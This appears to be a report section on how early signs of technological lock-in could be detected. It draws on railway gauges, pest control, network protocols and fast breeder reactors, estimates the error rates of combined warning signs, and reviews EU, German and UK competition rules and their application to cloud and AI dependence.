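A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. George Stephenson, who built some of the first British railways, used 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, according to *Path dependence*. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert, 2000) explains that North American railways chose their gauges partly by following different engineering traditions and partly to match their neighbours. By the 1860s the continent had nine regions, each with its own common gauge. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) found the same pattern in Britain, continental Europe and Australia, where chance events, reinforced by feedback, determined which gauge a region got and how far it spread.

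In 1870 most railways in the southern United States used a 5-foot gauge. In Australia, where the colonies' lines had not yet met, New South Wales used 4 feet 8½ inches, Victoria used 5 feet 3 inches and Queensland used 3 feet 6 inches.

Miles of track are a poor measure of sunk investment in a gauge, because most of a railway keeps its value when the rails move a few inches. Counting miles would have made the American South, which had thousands, look more worrying than the Australian colonies, which had a few hundred each. The sign of sunk investment is absent in both places. The sign of trained people is also absent, since a driver or a signalman needs no new skill on a different gauge. The switching cost is unknown. The German state of Baden had converted its railway in 1854–55, and the Dutch had converted their broad-gauge lines by 1866, which showed that a change was possible but not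 what it would cost in the American South or in Australia. The South and the Australian colonies each had a standard, in that neighbouring lines shared a gauge.

The Australian and southern US railway gauges differed in official backing. The Australian colonies owned most of their railways and had each chosen a gauge. In the United States, private companies ran the southern lines, and in 1863 Congress chose a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches for the transcontinental railway.

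Railways in the American South changed gauge in 1886. The companies agreed on a date at a meeting in February, and their staff spent the spring preparing. They drove in a row of spikes to mark one rail's new position, loosened the spikes that held the rail in place, and refitted the wheels of locomotives and wagons. On 31 May and 1 June, crews moved the rail 3 inches inward along more than 11,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the northern one for trains to run through. Puffert attributes the end of America's mix of gauges to growing traffic between regions and growing cooperation among railways. The southern companies already worked together in a cartel, which made it easier to agree on a date.

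An assessor could have learned before then that the switching cost was low. The Illinois Central, for example, had converted its New Orleans line in 1881. A few such conversions would have been better evidence of that cost than any count of track or rolling stock.

The New South Wales and Victorian railways met at Albury, on the border, in 1883, but their gauges differed, so travellers had to change trains there. In 1921 a royal commission recommended one gauge for the whole country, but ten years later the states had still not converted their networks. Passengers had to change trains between Sydney and Melbourne until 1962, and a single gauge did not connect all the mainland state capitals until 1995. Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes the remaining breaks of gauge in Australia and India as expensive burdens on commerce.

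Engineering explains part of the difference. Converting Victoria's track to the New South Wales gauge meant moving one rail 6½ inches, while Queensland's track would have had to be widened by 14½ inches, with new sleepers and sometimes wider cuttings and tunnels. But each colony also had its own government, budget and voters. People in border towns had reason to oppose a single gauge because the change of trains gave them work. In the American South, the companies that paid for the conversion also expected to gain from more traffic.

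### Pest control in 1950

Farmers had always protected their crops in several ways at once, by rotating crops, timing their sowing and relying on insects that eat pests. In the early 1940s, powerful synthetic insecticides such as DDT arrived. Kogan (1998), in *Integrated Pest Management*, writes that specialists then turned to testing chemicals and neglected pest biology and control methods that used no insecticide. He reports that others have called the period from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s the dark ages of pest control.

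In 1950 an assessor would have seen two signs of lock-in, because official advisers were recommending insecticides and most of the people who studied pests were learning to use them. A third sign, common standards, was absent, since a farmer could stop spraying without breaking any. The other two signs were unknown. Sprayers are not very expensive, but nobody had worked out how much of the manufacturers' investment had no other use. The switching cost was even harder to estimate, because it grew as spraying changed the insects on the farm. Insecticides also kill the insects that eat pests, and the pests that survive become resistant, so a farmer who stops spraying may lose more of the crop than one who never started.

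Warnings came in the late 1950s from biological control specialists, especially in California, and from people who worked on cotton and fruit. They had seen pests become resistant, come back in greater numbers after spraying, or multiply where they had not been a problem before. The US government did not start a large programme on alternatives until 1972, about fourteen years later, and the research took six more years. This response was far slower than the eight-year one in the earlier example, although the warnings were public and mostly right.

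The programme covered six crops, from cotton to pine trees, and its planners expected to cut the use of the more polluting insecticides by 40 to 50 percent within five years and perhaps by 70 to 80 percent within ten. Kogan writes that every crop system saw advances but that too few of the advisers who work with farmers took part. A later programme on four crops reported that farmers had adopted integrated pest management, which combines several methods, on about 66 percent of 5.76 million hectares. Most of that adoption still depended on chemicals. Its main indicators included checking the fields before deciding whether to spray, choosing more selective products and using lower doses.

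The new profession grew as well. By 1979, three-quarters of the 51 American entomology departments in one survey offered a course in integrated pest management, and the number of private crop consultants rose elevenfold between 1969 and 1985. Chemical control nevertheless remained dominant. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) explained why, despite claims that it was the worse technology, and the National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) raised doubts about how long farmers could go on depending on it. An assessor who relied on the growth figures would have wrongly concluded that farmers were about to abandon chemicals.

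Chemical pest control was much easier to abandon in some places. In the rice fields of Southeast Asia, spiders and other predators usually kept the brown planthopper below harmful numbers where farmers did not spray. Farmers had been spraying as insurance, or because official advisers and the industry recommended it, and gained little from it. After an outbreak in 1987, Indonesia's president banned 57 insecticides, and Kogan considers the ban a key to the success of the country's programme. The switching cost therefore depended on the crop, and a single estimate for the whole technology would have hidden the cases where a government could act at once.

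### Network standards in 1988

By the late 1980s many organisations wanted to connect computers from different makers, and they had two main options. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a set of standards that international committees had been writing since 1977. TCP/IP was the set of protocols that American researchers used on what became the internet.

OSI showed nearly every early sign of lock-in. Companies such as IBM, Digital and Honeywell had invested heavily in it, and hundreds of engineers attended its committees (Russell, 2013, *The Internet That Wasn't*). The committees published the general model in the mid-1980s, and standards for email, directories and other functions followed. In 1985 the National Research Council recommended that the US Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted the advice. In 1988 the Commerce Department required OSI in all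 computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990. Almost every government outside the United States opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015).

Press coverage added to the impression that OSI was on the rise and TCP/IP was a stopgap. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) lists a November 1985 article in the trade magazine Data Communications headlined "OSI Heading for Full Bloom". The managers of the subsidised American backbone did not allow commercial traffic on it until 1992.

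The only sign missing was high switching costs, because few organisations used OSI for everyday work. OSI's supporters had doubts within a year of the mandate. In 1989 one of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto standard, and in 1995 the US government stopped requiring OSI.

Explanations for the failure differ. Russell blames the committees' openness. Anyone with an interest could take part, and companies and telephone monopolies used this right to protect their businesses. When computer engineers and telephone engineers could not agree on how to send data, OSI included both methods, which made it larger and more complicated. TCP/IP was also free, whereas companies building OSI products had to buy the standards on paper, one copy at a time. In *OSI*, a reply to Russell on an internet history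 mailing list, Chiappa (2013) thinks Russell's article gives too much weight to the committees. He thinks TCP/IP's existing users mattered a great deal, because people join a network to reach others.

Chiappa's explanation is more useful for an early warning, because counting users is easier than judging a committee's work. The evidence was available by 1988. The US government had paid to add TCP/IP to a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and since 1983 its contractors had needed the protocol to stay connected. Companies such as Cisco and 3Com were selling equipment to large organisations that wanted to connect their networks immediately. In October 1988 the magazine InfoWorld reported on a trade show whose network connected products from 54 vendors.

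OSI would have qualified for at least three of the five rungs on the ladder for standards in 1988, because it had a committee, published specifications and a place in procurement. The AI protocol MCP qualifies for as many today. But TCP/IP would also have qualified for about as many, because the Defense Department had published it as a standard and required it on its own research network. The two differed on the third rung, because people were already using TCP/IP products from many makers together. An assessor should probably give that rung more weight than the committees below it or the mandates above it.

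### Internet addresses in 1996

The success of TCP/IP also created a lock-in. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in general use, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. Engineers knew by the early 1990s that this would not be enough, and at a meeting in July 1992 they discussed replacing IPv4 with a protocol from OSI.

Engineers rejected the plan to adopt an OSI protocol, and the reasons are in dispute. Russell treats their protest at the meeting as evidence of their bias against OSI. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who belonged to the group that managed the internet's technical standards, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance against the other candidates until the internet's governing board chose it too early, which inflamed an older quarrel over the board's authority. Either way, the argument took up time when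 the network was growing fast. The network grew from about a million computers in 1992 to about ten million in early 1996, by which time engineers had defined a successor protocol, IPv6.

An assessor looking at IPv4 in 1996 would have marked switching costs, standards and trained people as present. A computer that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4, so anyone who moved early had to run both. All networks followed the IPv4 specification, and network engineers learned it. Sunk investment was small because routers and computers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and no government required IPv4.

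The warning was correct, but it came too late to help. IPv6 carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013, seventeen years after its definition, and in late 2024 Google measured it on somewhat less than half of its users' connections. If a technology is locked in when replacing it takes more than ten years, IPv4 was already locked in by 1996. Networks had much longer to prepare for the address shortage, because the central stock of IPv4 addresses did not run out until 2011, nineteen years after the July 1992 meeting. But network operators had learned to put many devices behind a single address, which worked well enough that no one network had a strong reason to move to IPv6 first.

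Companies buy and sell IPv4 addresses, often for tens of dollars each, and these prices are a useful measure of dependence on IPv4. A company that pays $30 for an address believes that managing without it would cost more than $30.

The same network had changed protocols quickly once before. On 1 January 1983 the US research agency ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, which forced its contractors to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. The network then had a few hundred computers, which ARPA could cut off, but by 1996 it had grown to ten million and no single organisation could cut them off.

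### Fast breeders in 1971

A fast breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, because it turns the common form of uranium into plutonium. Governments wanted breeders because they expected uranium to become scarce as more countries built reactors. In June 1971 President Nixon made the breeder a national priority and promised a demonstration plant by 1980. Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had breeder programmes.

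The signs marked for 1971 are the same as those for light water in 1955. Governments had spent heavily on test reactors and laboratories that had little other use, they had publicly committed to the technology, and specialised institutes were training people in it. There were no common standards and no users who would have lost anything by abandoning it.

| Country | What happened | Years after 1971 |
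|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress stopped paying for the demonstration plant at Clinch River in 1983 | 12 |
| West Germany | The plant at Kalkar was complete but never started, and the government cancelled it in 1991 | 20 |
| France | The government decided in 1997 to close Superphénix, the largest breeder ever built | 26 |
| Japan | The government decided in 2016 to decommission Monju, which had a sodium fire in 1995 | 45 |

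Uranium stayed plentiful and cheap, and breeders cost more to build than light-water reactors. Most breeders use liquid sodium coolant, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. The United States also worried about the spread of plutonium. Power companies kept buying light-water reactors. Russia has run a breeder since 1980, and China and India are still working on theirs.

The signs predicted how long governments would keep paying. Japan took 21 years after the fire at Monju to give up the reactor, a kind of delay that Hughes's idea of momentum describes well. Money, laboratories and specialists held the government programme in place, but the electricity supply never came to depend on it. An assessment of whether a technology is becoming irreversible therefore needs to specify whether it means that the programme is hard to end or that the wider system depends on the technology.

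### The results

| Technology and date | Sunk investment | Switching costs | Standards | Official backing | Trained people | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors, 1955 | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Locked in by 1970 | 15 years |
| Australian gauges, 1870 | Absent | Unknown | Present | Present | Absent | Locked in by 1921 | At most 51 years |
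| Chemical pest control, 1950 | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Present | Present | Locked in by 1972 | At most 22 years |
| IPv4, 1996 | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Already locked in | None |
| Southern US gauge, 1870 | Absent | Unknown | Present | Absent | Absent | Changed in 1886 | – |
| OSI, 1988 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Abandoned by 1995 | – |
| Fast breeders, 1971 | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Mostly abandoned, 1983–2016 | – |

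The lead time is the time between the chosen date and lock-in. For Australia and pest control it is an upper limit, because lock-in may have happened well before the failed attempts that prove it.

Counting the signs would not have predicted which technologies lasted. The four that lasted averaged 2.5 signs, and the three that people abandoned averaged 2.7. OSI, one of the abandoned three, had the most. Light water and the fast breeder have identical rows, so no formula that uses only these five signs could tell them apart.

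Official backing and trained people appeared well before lock-in in light-water reactors and pest control, but they were just as visible for OSI and the fast breeder, neither of which became locked in. Governments often backed technologies that people did not come to depend on. Heavy investment can also occur without lock-in, particularly when the money comes from sponsors instead of users. The clearest early sign in the pest-control case was that specialists had stopped studying the alternatives. This was visible in the 1940s, before the first warnings. It would not have wrongly suggested lock-in for OSI or the breeder, because engineers were still working on TCP/IP in 1988 and power companies were still running light-water plants in 1971.

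Switching costs never pointed to the wrong technology, but they were little use as a warning. An assessor could establish them at the chosen date in only one of the four cases that lasted, IPv4, and by then it was too late. This is to be expected, because switching costs are so close to the definition of lock-in. Standards were present in two of the cases that lasted and two that did not. The safety rules for light-water plants came after the design had become dominant.

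Unlike the other technologies, the fast breeder and OSI had few or no people depending on them. Nobody needed a breeder for their daily work in 1971, and few people needed OSI in 1988, whereas the US Navy already had a submarine that ran on light water in 1955. An assessor could therefore ask whether anyone would have to stop doing something if the technology disappeared tomorrow. That question also matches the no-fallback share, the one sign that these cases cannot test.

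Everyday use alone does not lock in a technology. The 5-foot gauge was in everyday use across the American South, yet the railways replaced it in two days in 1886. The South and ARPA's network in 1983 both had people who could make everyone change at the same time, while the Australian states and the internet of 1996 did not. The number of independent organisations that would have to agree on a change is easy to count early, and might be worth adding to the list of signs.

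### How far to trust seven rows

Everyday use and the number of decision-makers were drawn from these seven cases after the outcomes were known, so they naturally fit the cases and need to be tested on other technologies. Even so, everyday use cannot explain why light-water reactors beat gas-cooled ones, because gas-cooled reactors were also in use, making plutonium for weapons in Britain and France.

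The cases are also unrepresentative. Economists studied reactors, gauges and pesticides because they looked like good examples of path dependence, and historians seldom study technologies that came and went without trouble. Russell notes that hardly anyone except its veterans remembers OSI. Goldstein and colleagues observe that it is often difficult to tell whether writers use "lock-in" as a theory or as a description of what they observed. A set of cases drawn from a complete list, such as every network standard or power technology that governments funded in one decade, would contain many more failures, and the signs would probably look less reliable.

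Hindsight also affects the marks. If an assessor had counted miles of track as sunk investment, that sign would have been present in all three abandoned cases. If the two signs marked unknown for pest control had been marked present, the average for the lasting technologies would have risen from 2.5 to 3.0 and exceeded the average for the others. The choice of date matters too. Moving the light-water case from 1955 to 1965 would add switching costs to the signs present, because power companies had begun to order plants by then, and would cut the lead time to five years.

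Historians could reduce the problem by having two people assess each case separately, using only documents written before the chosen date. Ideally, neither would know the outcome, although that is hard to arrange for something as famous as the internet. Less famous technologies would be easier to disguise, and there are far more of them.

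## Combining the signs into a warning and estimating its errors

Counting signs in the seven historical cases did not separate the technologies that lasted from those that people abandoned. An assessor who still wants to combine the signs needs to know how often each one is wrong. The hit rate is the share of technologies heading for lock-in for which the sign crosses its threshold in time. The false alarm rate is the share of other technologies for which the sign also crosses its threshold. The base rate is the share of comparable technologies that become locked in, whatever the signs showed.

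Suppose 20 out of 100 technologies will lock in, and a sign has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 40 percent. The sign will cross its threshold for 16 of the 20 and for 32 of the other 80, so 16 of its 48 alarms, or one in three, are correct. The other two-thirds are false, even though the false alarm rate is 40 percent, because that rate applies to the technologies that stay open, which are four times as numerous as those that lock in.

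This sign is more informative when it stays below its threshold. Four of the 52 technologies below the threshold lock in, so the risk falls from 20 percent to 8 percent.

If a second sign has the same rates and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, both signs cross their thresholds for an average of 12.8 of the 20 technologies that lock in and 12.8 of the 80 that do not. An alarm that requires both signs is therefore right half the time. This figure depends heavily on the base rate of lock-in.

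| Base rate | Chance of lock-in after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |

Nobody can look up the base rate for AI, because it depends on which technologies AI is compared with. The rate is probably low among government-sponsored network standards but may be high among software that hospitals use every day, and AI note-writing could belong to either group. An assessor should calculate the result for several base rates and report the range.

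Official backing distinguished lock-in less well in the historical cases than in the invented ones. It was present in three of the four technologies that lasted and two of the three that did not. If 20 percent of technologies lock in, an alarm with those rates raises the chance of lock-in to only 22 percent. This estimate is uncertain because three out of four is statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

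### Why more signs add less than they seem to

In practice, the signs are rarely independent. As a technology spreads, its owners invest more, colleges train more people in it and committees write standards for it, whether or not anyone could still switch to an alternative.

Suppose each sign responds only to wide use, crossing its threshold for 90 percent of technologies in wide use and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 technologies, 200 lock in, and 175 of those are in wide use. Of the 800 that do not lock in, 300 are in wide use. Each sign still has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 40 percent. But two alarms together are now right 36 percent of the time instead of 50, and six alarms are right only 37 percent of the time, because every alarm is evidence of the same thing, wide use.

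The remedy is to compare technologies that are about equally popular and see which signs still differ. Investment and graduate numbers will probably differ little. Failed drills and the number of organisations that would have to agree on a change are more likely to distinguish a locked-in technology from one that is only popular, although nobody has tested this on a proper sample.

### Four ways to combine the signs

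A checklist counts the signs that have crossed their thresholds and gives a warning when the count reaches a fixed number. Its errors are easy to calculate if the signs are independent. This table uses three signs with the invented rates and a base rate of 20 percent.

| Alarm when | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three crosses | 99% | 78% | 24% |
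| At least two cross | 90% | 35% | 39% |
| All three cross | 51% | 6% | 67% |

A checklist is easy to verify and requires no agreement on how to weight the signs, but it counts a committee's first meeting as much as a hospital's loss of its last typists.

A weighted index corrects this by giving more weight to better signs, but the right weights are hard to find. *Indicators of discontinuous technological change* (Ehrnberg and Jacobsson, 1997) looked for early signals in two technology changes in the machine tool industry. When computer-controlled tools replaced conventional ones, the first signs were changes in relative prices and the arrival of new firms, while patents and publications rose only once the new tools were already spreading. In the next change, to flexible manufacturing systems, new firms and publications appeared some years before wide use. Weights fitted to the first change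 would have undervalued publications in the second. Both changes involved the arrival of a technology rather than lock-in, but a lock-in index would face the same problem with even fewer cases. Averaging can also hide a serious problem. If five signs score 2 out of 10 and the no-fallback share scores 10, the average is only 3.3.

The weakest-link method rates a technology by its hardest obstacle. This fits how reversal works, because a hospital that could retrain its staff in two months would still have to wait fifteen for recertification. But because the method takes the worst of several uncertain measurements, one bad estimate is enough to raise an alarm. If six independent signs each have a false alarm rate of 10 percent, at least one will give a false alarm for 47 percent of the technologies that stay open.

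The last option is a rule that triggers a review whenever a drill shows that a fallback has been lost. If staff could run a function without AI last year but fail the drill this year, someone has to find out why and decide whether to restore the fallback. The rule needs no weights, and good results on other signs cannot offset the failure. However, the warning comes late, and the rule covers only organisations that hold drills and gives managers a reason to make them easy.

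This rule seems best for a single organisation, because a review costs little and a failed drill is close to what the assessor cares about. It would be a poor basis for restricting a technology nationally. A checklist of a few signs with different causes is easier to defend for that purpose than an index whose weights nobody can justify.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

How much evidence to require before acting depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that acting on a technology that would have stayed open wastes £1 million. Failing to act on one that locks in costs more than acting in time would have. The table gives the total cost of both mistakes across 100 technologies for three values of this extra cost, using the same three signs and base rate as before.

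| Extra loss from acting too late | Act on any one sign | Act on two | Act on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | £63m | £32m | **£25m** |
| £10 million | £64m | **£49m** | £103m |
| £30 million | **£68m** | £91m | £298m |

The assessor should act when the chance of lock-in exceeds the cost of a needless action divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed lock-in. If a needless action costs £1 million and a missed lock-in costs £10 million, the assessor should act when the chance is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. When two of the three signs have crossed their thresholds, the chance is 25 percent, so the assessor should act. When only one has, it is 5 percent, so the assessor should wait.

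The estimate of the extra loss should account for the possibility that lock-in does no harm. If people would regret only a third of lock-ins, an apparent loss of £30 million becomes an expected loss of £10 million, and the best rule changes from requiring one sign to requiring two. The cost of acting too early should also include the benefits users give up while a restriction is in force, which are easy to leave out because they never appear in a budget.

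Some responses are more expensive or disruptive than others, so one set of signs can have several thresholds. A government might ask for drills after one alarm, pay to keep a training course open after two, and bar new contracts only after three.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have looked for a warning that does not depend on choosing the right signs. In a 2009 review in Nature, Marten Scheffer and colleagues described how some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. A clear lake, for instance, can absorb fertiliser for years and then suddenly turn murky, but before it does, it takes longer and longer to settle after a disturbance.

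Suppose a system is 8 units away from its normal level. If it closes half the remaining gap every month, it is 4, 2 and then 1 unit away. If it closes only a tenth, it is still 5.8 units away after three months. The effects of old shocks then last long enough to add to those of new ones, so successive readings become more alike and vary more overall. In this example, the correlation between successive months rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the variance roughly quadruples. An analyst can look for both changes in ordinary records without knowing what is causing them.

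In two 2012 papers, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings tested how reliable such warnings are. In one, they simulated systems that were approaching a tipping point and systems that were not, and measured how often the usual statistics failed to distinguish them. Error rates were often high, even under favourable assumptions. A method that compared explicit models of the system did better, but the analyst needed a suitable model to use it.

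Boettiger and Hastings's other paper examined the common practice of testing these warnings on records of systems already known to have collapsed. They simulated systems that had flipped purely by chance, with no tipping point approaching, and found that the usual statistics raised false alarms unusually often in that group. Testing signs of lock-in only on famous lock-ins risks a similar error.

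Using slower recovery as a warning also requires a system with a normal state to return to, which is a problem for technology. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the lead before lock-in changes like a series of coin tosses. A sudden gain of ten adopters does not fade, so there is no recovery to slow down, and the method would give no warning.

Park and colleagues' model of delegation to AI does have such a state. If people who have kept their skills briefly hand more work to AI, they return to doing it themselves at a speed proportional to 1 − K, where K is the AI's capability. They return 2.5 times more slowly at a K of 0.8 than at 0.5, so a long record of people's behaviour after busy periods could in principle show the danger growing. But simulated skill falls most steeply at a K of about 0.85, before the recovery speed reaches zero at a K of 1, because random variation pushes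 people out of the skilled state first. Park and colleagues compare this to similar collapses in ecology. At 0.85 people return 3.3 times more slowly than at 0.5, and an analyst would have no way of knowing that this was slow enough to worry about.

The closest attempt with real adoption data concerns a technology losing its hold. Chris Boulton, Joshua Buxton and Timothy Lenton studied how often visitors to a British car-sales website viewed adverts for electric cars between 2018 and 2023. Sudden rises in fuel prices temporarily increased electric cars' share of views, and these increases took longer to fade over the years. The researchers interpreted this as a weakening of the hold of petrol and diesel cars. The data were daily, but they measured browsing rather than purchases.

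Assessors of AI would usually have far less data. Five years of quarterly figures give only 20 readings, too few to easily distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. The method is therefore more promising for suppliers and regulators with daily usage records than for those relying on published surveys. Suppliers and regulators could check whether staff who switch to AI during a busy week still go back to their old methods afterwards, and how long that takes.

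### Laws that act before a market tips

Competition authorities already have to decide when a company's position is becoming hard to reverse.

| Jurisdiction | Test | How far it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The company has an "entrenched and durable position", or will foreseeably have one | The "near future" |
| Germany | A company with superior market power hinders rivals from building their own network effects, creating a serious danger to competition | No fixed period |
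| United Kingdom | The company has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance | At least five years |

The EU test comes from the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The European Commission presumes that a company is one if it crosses three sets of thresholds:

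- It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and provides the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has had that many users in each of the last three financial years. This is the numerical test of an entrenched and durable position.

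These thresholds cannot give an early warning. A service meets the user threshold only after it has had at least 45 million users for three years. The company then has two months to notify the Commission, the Commission has 45 working days to designate it, and the company has another six months to comply. This takes about three years and ten months from the start of the first qualifying year.

The thresholds also measure size, which is only loosely related to lock-in, so the Act lets companies argue that they are exceptions. In September 2023 the Commission designated 22 services. Seven others, including Gmail and Apple's iMessage, had also crossed the thresholds, but the Commission accepted that they were not important gateways, in four cases after a longer investigation. By the Commission's judgement, the thresholds were therefore right for 22 of 29 services. That is a good record for a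 simple rule, but the Commission was judging whether the services were important gateways, which does not establish whether users could leave them.

To catch companies below the thresholds, the Commission can examine other evidence, including network effects and users' switching costs. It did this with the iPad's operating system, which it designated in April 2024 partly because it found that users were locked in.

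The provision closest to an early warning covers companies whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. In the Act's preamble, the European Union says it is appropriate to intervene "before the market tips irreversibly" and names high relative growth and market value as useful evidence that a company's position will become entrenched. The Commission can act on weaker evidence in these cases, but it may impose only a few duties, chiefly ones that make it easier to switch services or use several at once. This limit is a sensible response to the error rates, because a false alarm does less harm when the remedy is light.

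Germany's rule, which took effect in 2021, prohibits companies with superior power in a market with network effects from obstructing rivals in a way that seriously endangers competition, for example by rewarding customers for not using a competing platform. It applies even to companies that do not dominate their market. Requiring the authority to identify harmful behaviour should reduce false alarms, but the rule does not cover markets that tip because people like the leading product.

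Britain's test, set out in a 2024 law, requires the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to look at least five years ahead, taking into account developments it can foresee if it does not intervene. The CMA must apply this test when it decides on Microsoft's business software. Looking five years ahead is ambitious for a market that includes AI tools, but the CMA must record its expectations, so outsiders can later check its forecasts against what happened.

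All three laws deal with the power of particular companies, so they could catch provider lock-in but not lock-in to AI itself.

### The European cloud investigations

Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are the most relevant test of the EU's approach. They are the largest and second largest in the EU but fall below the Act's numerical thresholds. One of these, a minimum of 45 million users, suits a social network better than a service sold mostly to organisations.

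On 18 November 2025, the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced an investigation of each service. A third investigation examines whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate both Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their leading positions over many years, apparent lock-in effects and high switching costs. It also says that the companies' AI tools and partnerships are a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider, and that both companies keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. If that is right, AI is strengthening an older form of provider lock-in. The announcement gives no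 figures for switching costs.

The Act sets targets of six months for preliminary findings and twelve for a decision, and the Commission has missed both. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the decision was in draft. At the end of November, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, two people with direct knowledge still expected the decision within weeks and said the companies would face new conditions as well as the existing duties. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply, so the duties will not apply to them before mid-2027, more than a year and a half after the investigations began.

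AWS points to healthy competition in Europe and objects to overlapping rules. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Google had 14 percent of the world market in early 2026, against 28 percent for AWS and 21 percent for Azure. Microsoft has an obvious interest in this argument, but any test that relies on long-established leadership can miss a company whose power is still growing. If Google were growing fast enough to become entrenched, regulators could address it through the provision for positions not yet entrenched.

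If the preliminary view is correct, the numerical thresholds in this case missed the two biggest cloud providers in the EU, and correcting the mistake took an investigation of more than a year. An assessor who designs a threshold for AI should therefore decide in advance who can override it, on what evidence and by when.

### When a sign becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. When an organisation faces a penalty for a high score, changing the measurement is usually easier than reducing its dependence.

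The invented organisation has 50 critical functions, 11 of which have no tested non-AI fallback. Five of those 11 have no written plan either. Its managers can lower the reported share of functions without a fallback without making the organisation any less dependent on AI. If a regulator counts only written plans, they can write five documents and cut the reported share from 10 percent to zero, while the share without a tested fallback stays at 22 percent. If the regulator counts tested fallbacks, they can relabel four of the 11 functions as non-critical, which lowers the share to 7 out of 46, or 15 percent. Or they can split 20 functions that do have fallbacks into two each, which gives 11 out of 70, or 16 percent.

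Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act addresses the same trick. It forbids companies to split up their services to stay below the thresholds, and the Commission can demand information if it suspects that they have. A regulator of critical functions could likewise keep its own list of functions for each sector and require a reason for every removal.

Openness is also easy to fake. A supplier can let customers export their data in a format that no rival can read, or publish a standard that leaves out the features customers rely on. Lawmakers see a similar risk in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would label cloud services by how well they protect European control. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the bill warned of "label shopping" and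 "sovereignty washing", and want common standards and accredited auditors. A more direct check is to pay an independent firm to move a sample customer to a rival using only the published tools, and record how long it takes.

Some companies will want the score to look worse. A supplier facing a ban gains if the government believes nobody can replace it, and so do contractors who prefer its product. Estimates of switching costs from either should count for less than a timed trial.

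Surprise drills make manipulation harder because managers cannot bring in extra staff for the day. Comparing them with announced drills also lets a regulator estimate how much manipulation occurs. If 80 percent of fallbacks pass when staff know the date and 50 percent pass when they do not, the regulator should use the lower figure and treat the gap as a measure of how much announcing a drill inflates the pass rate.
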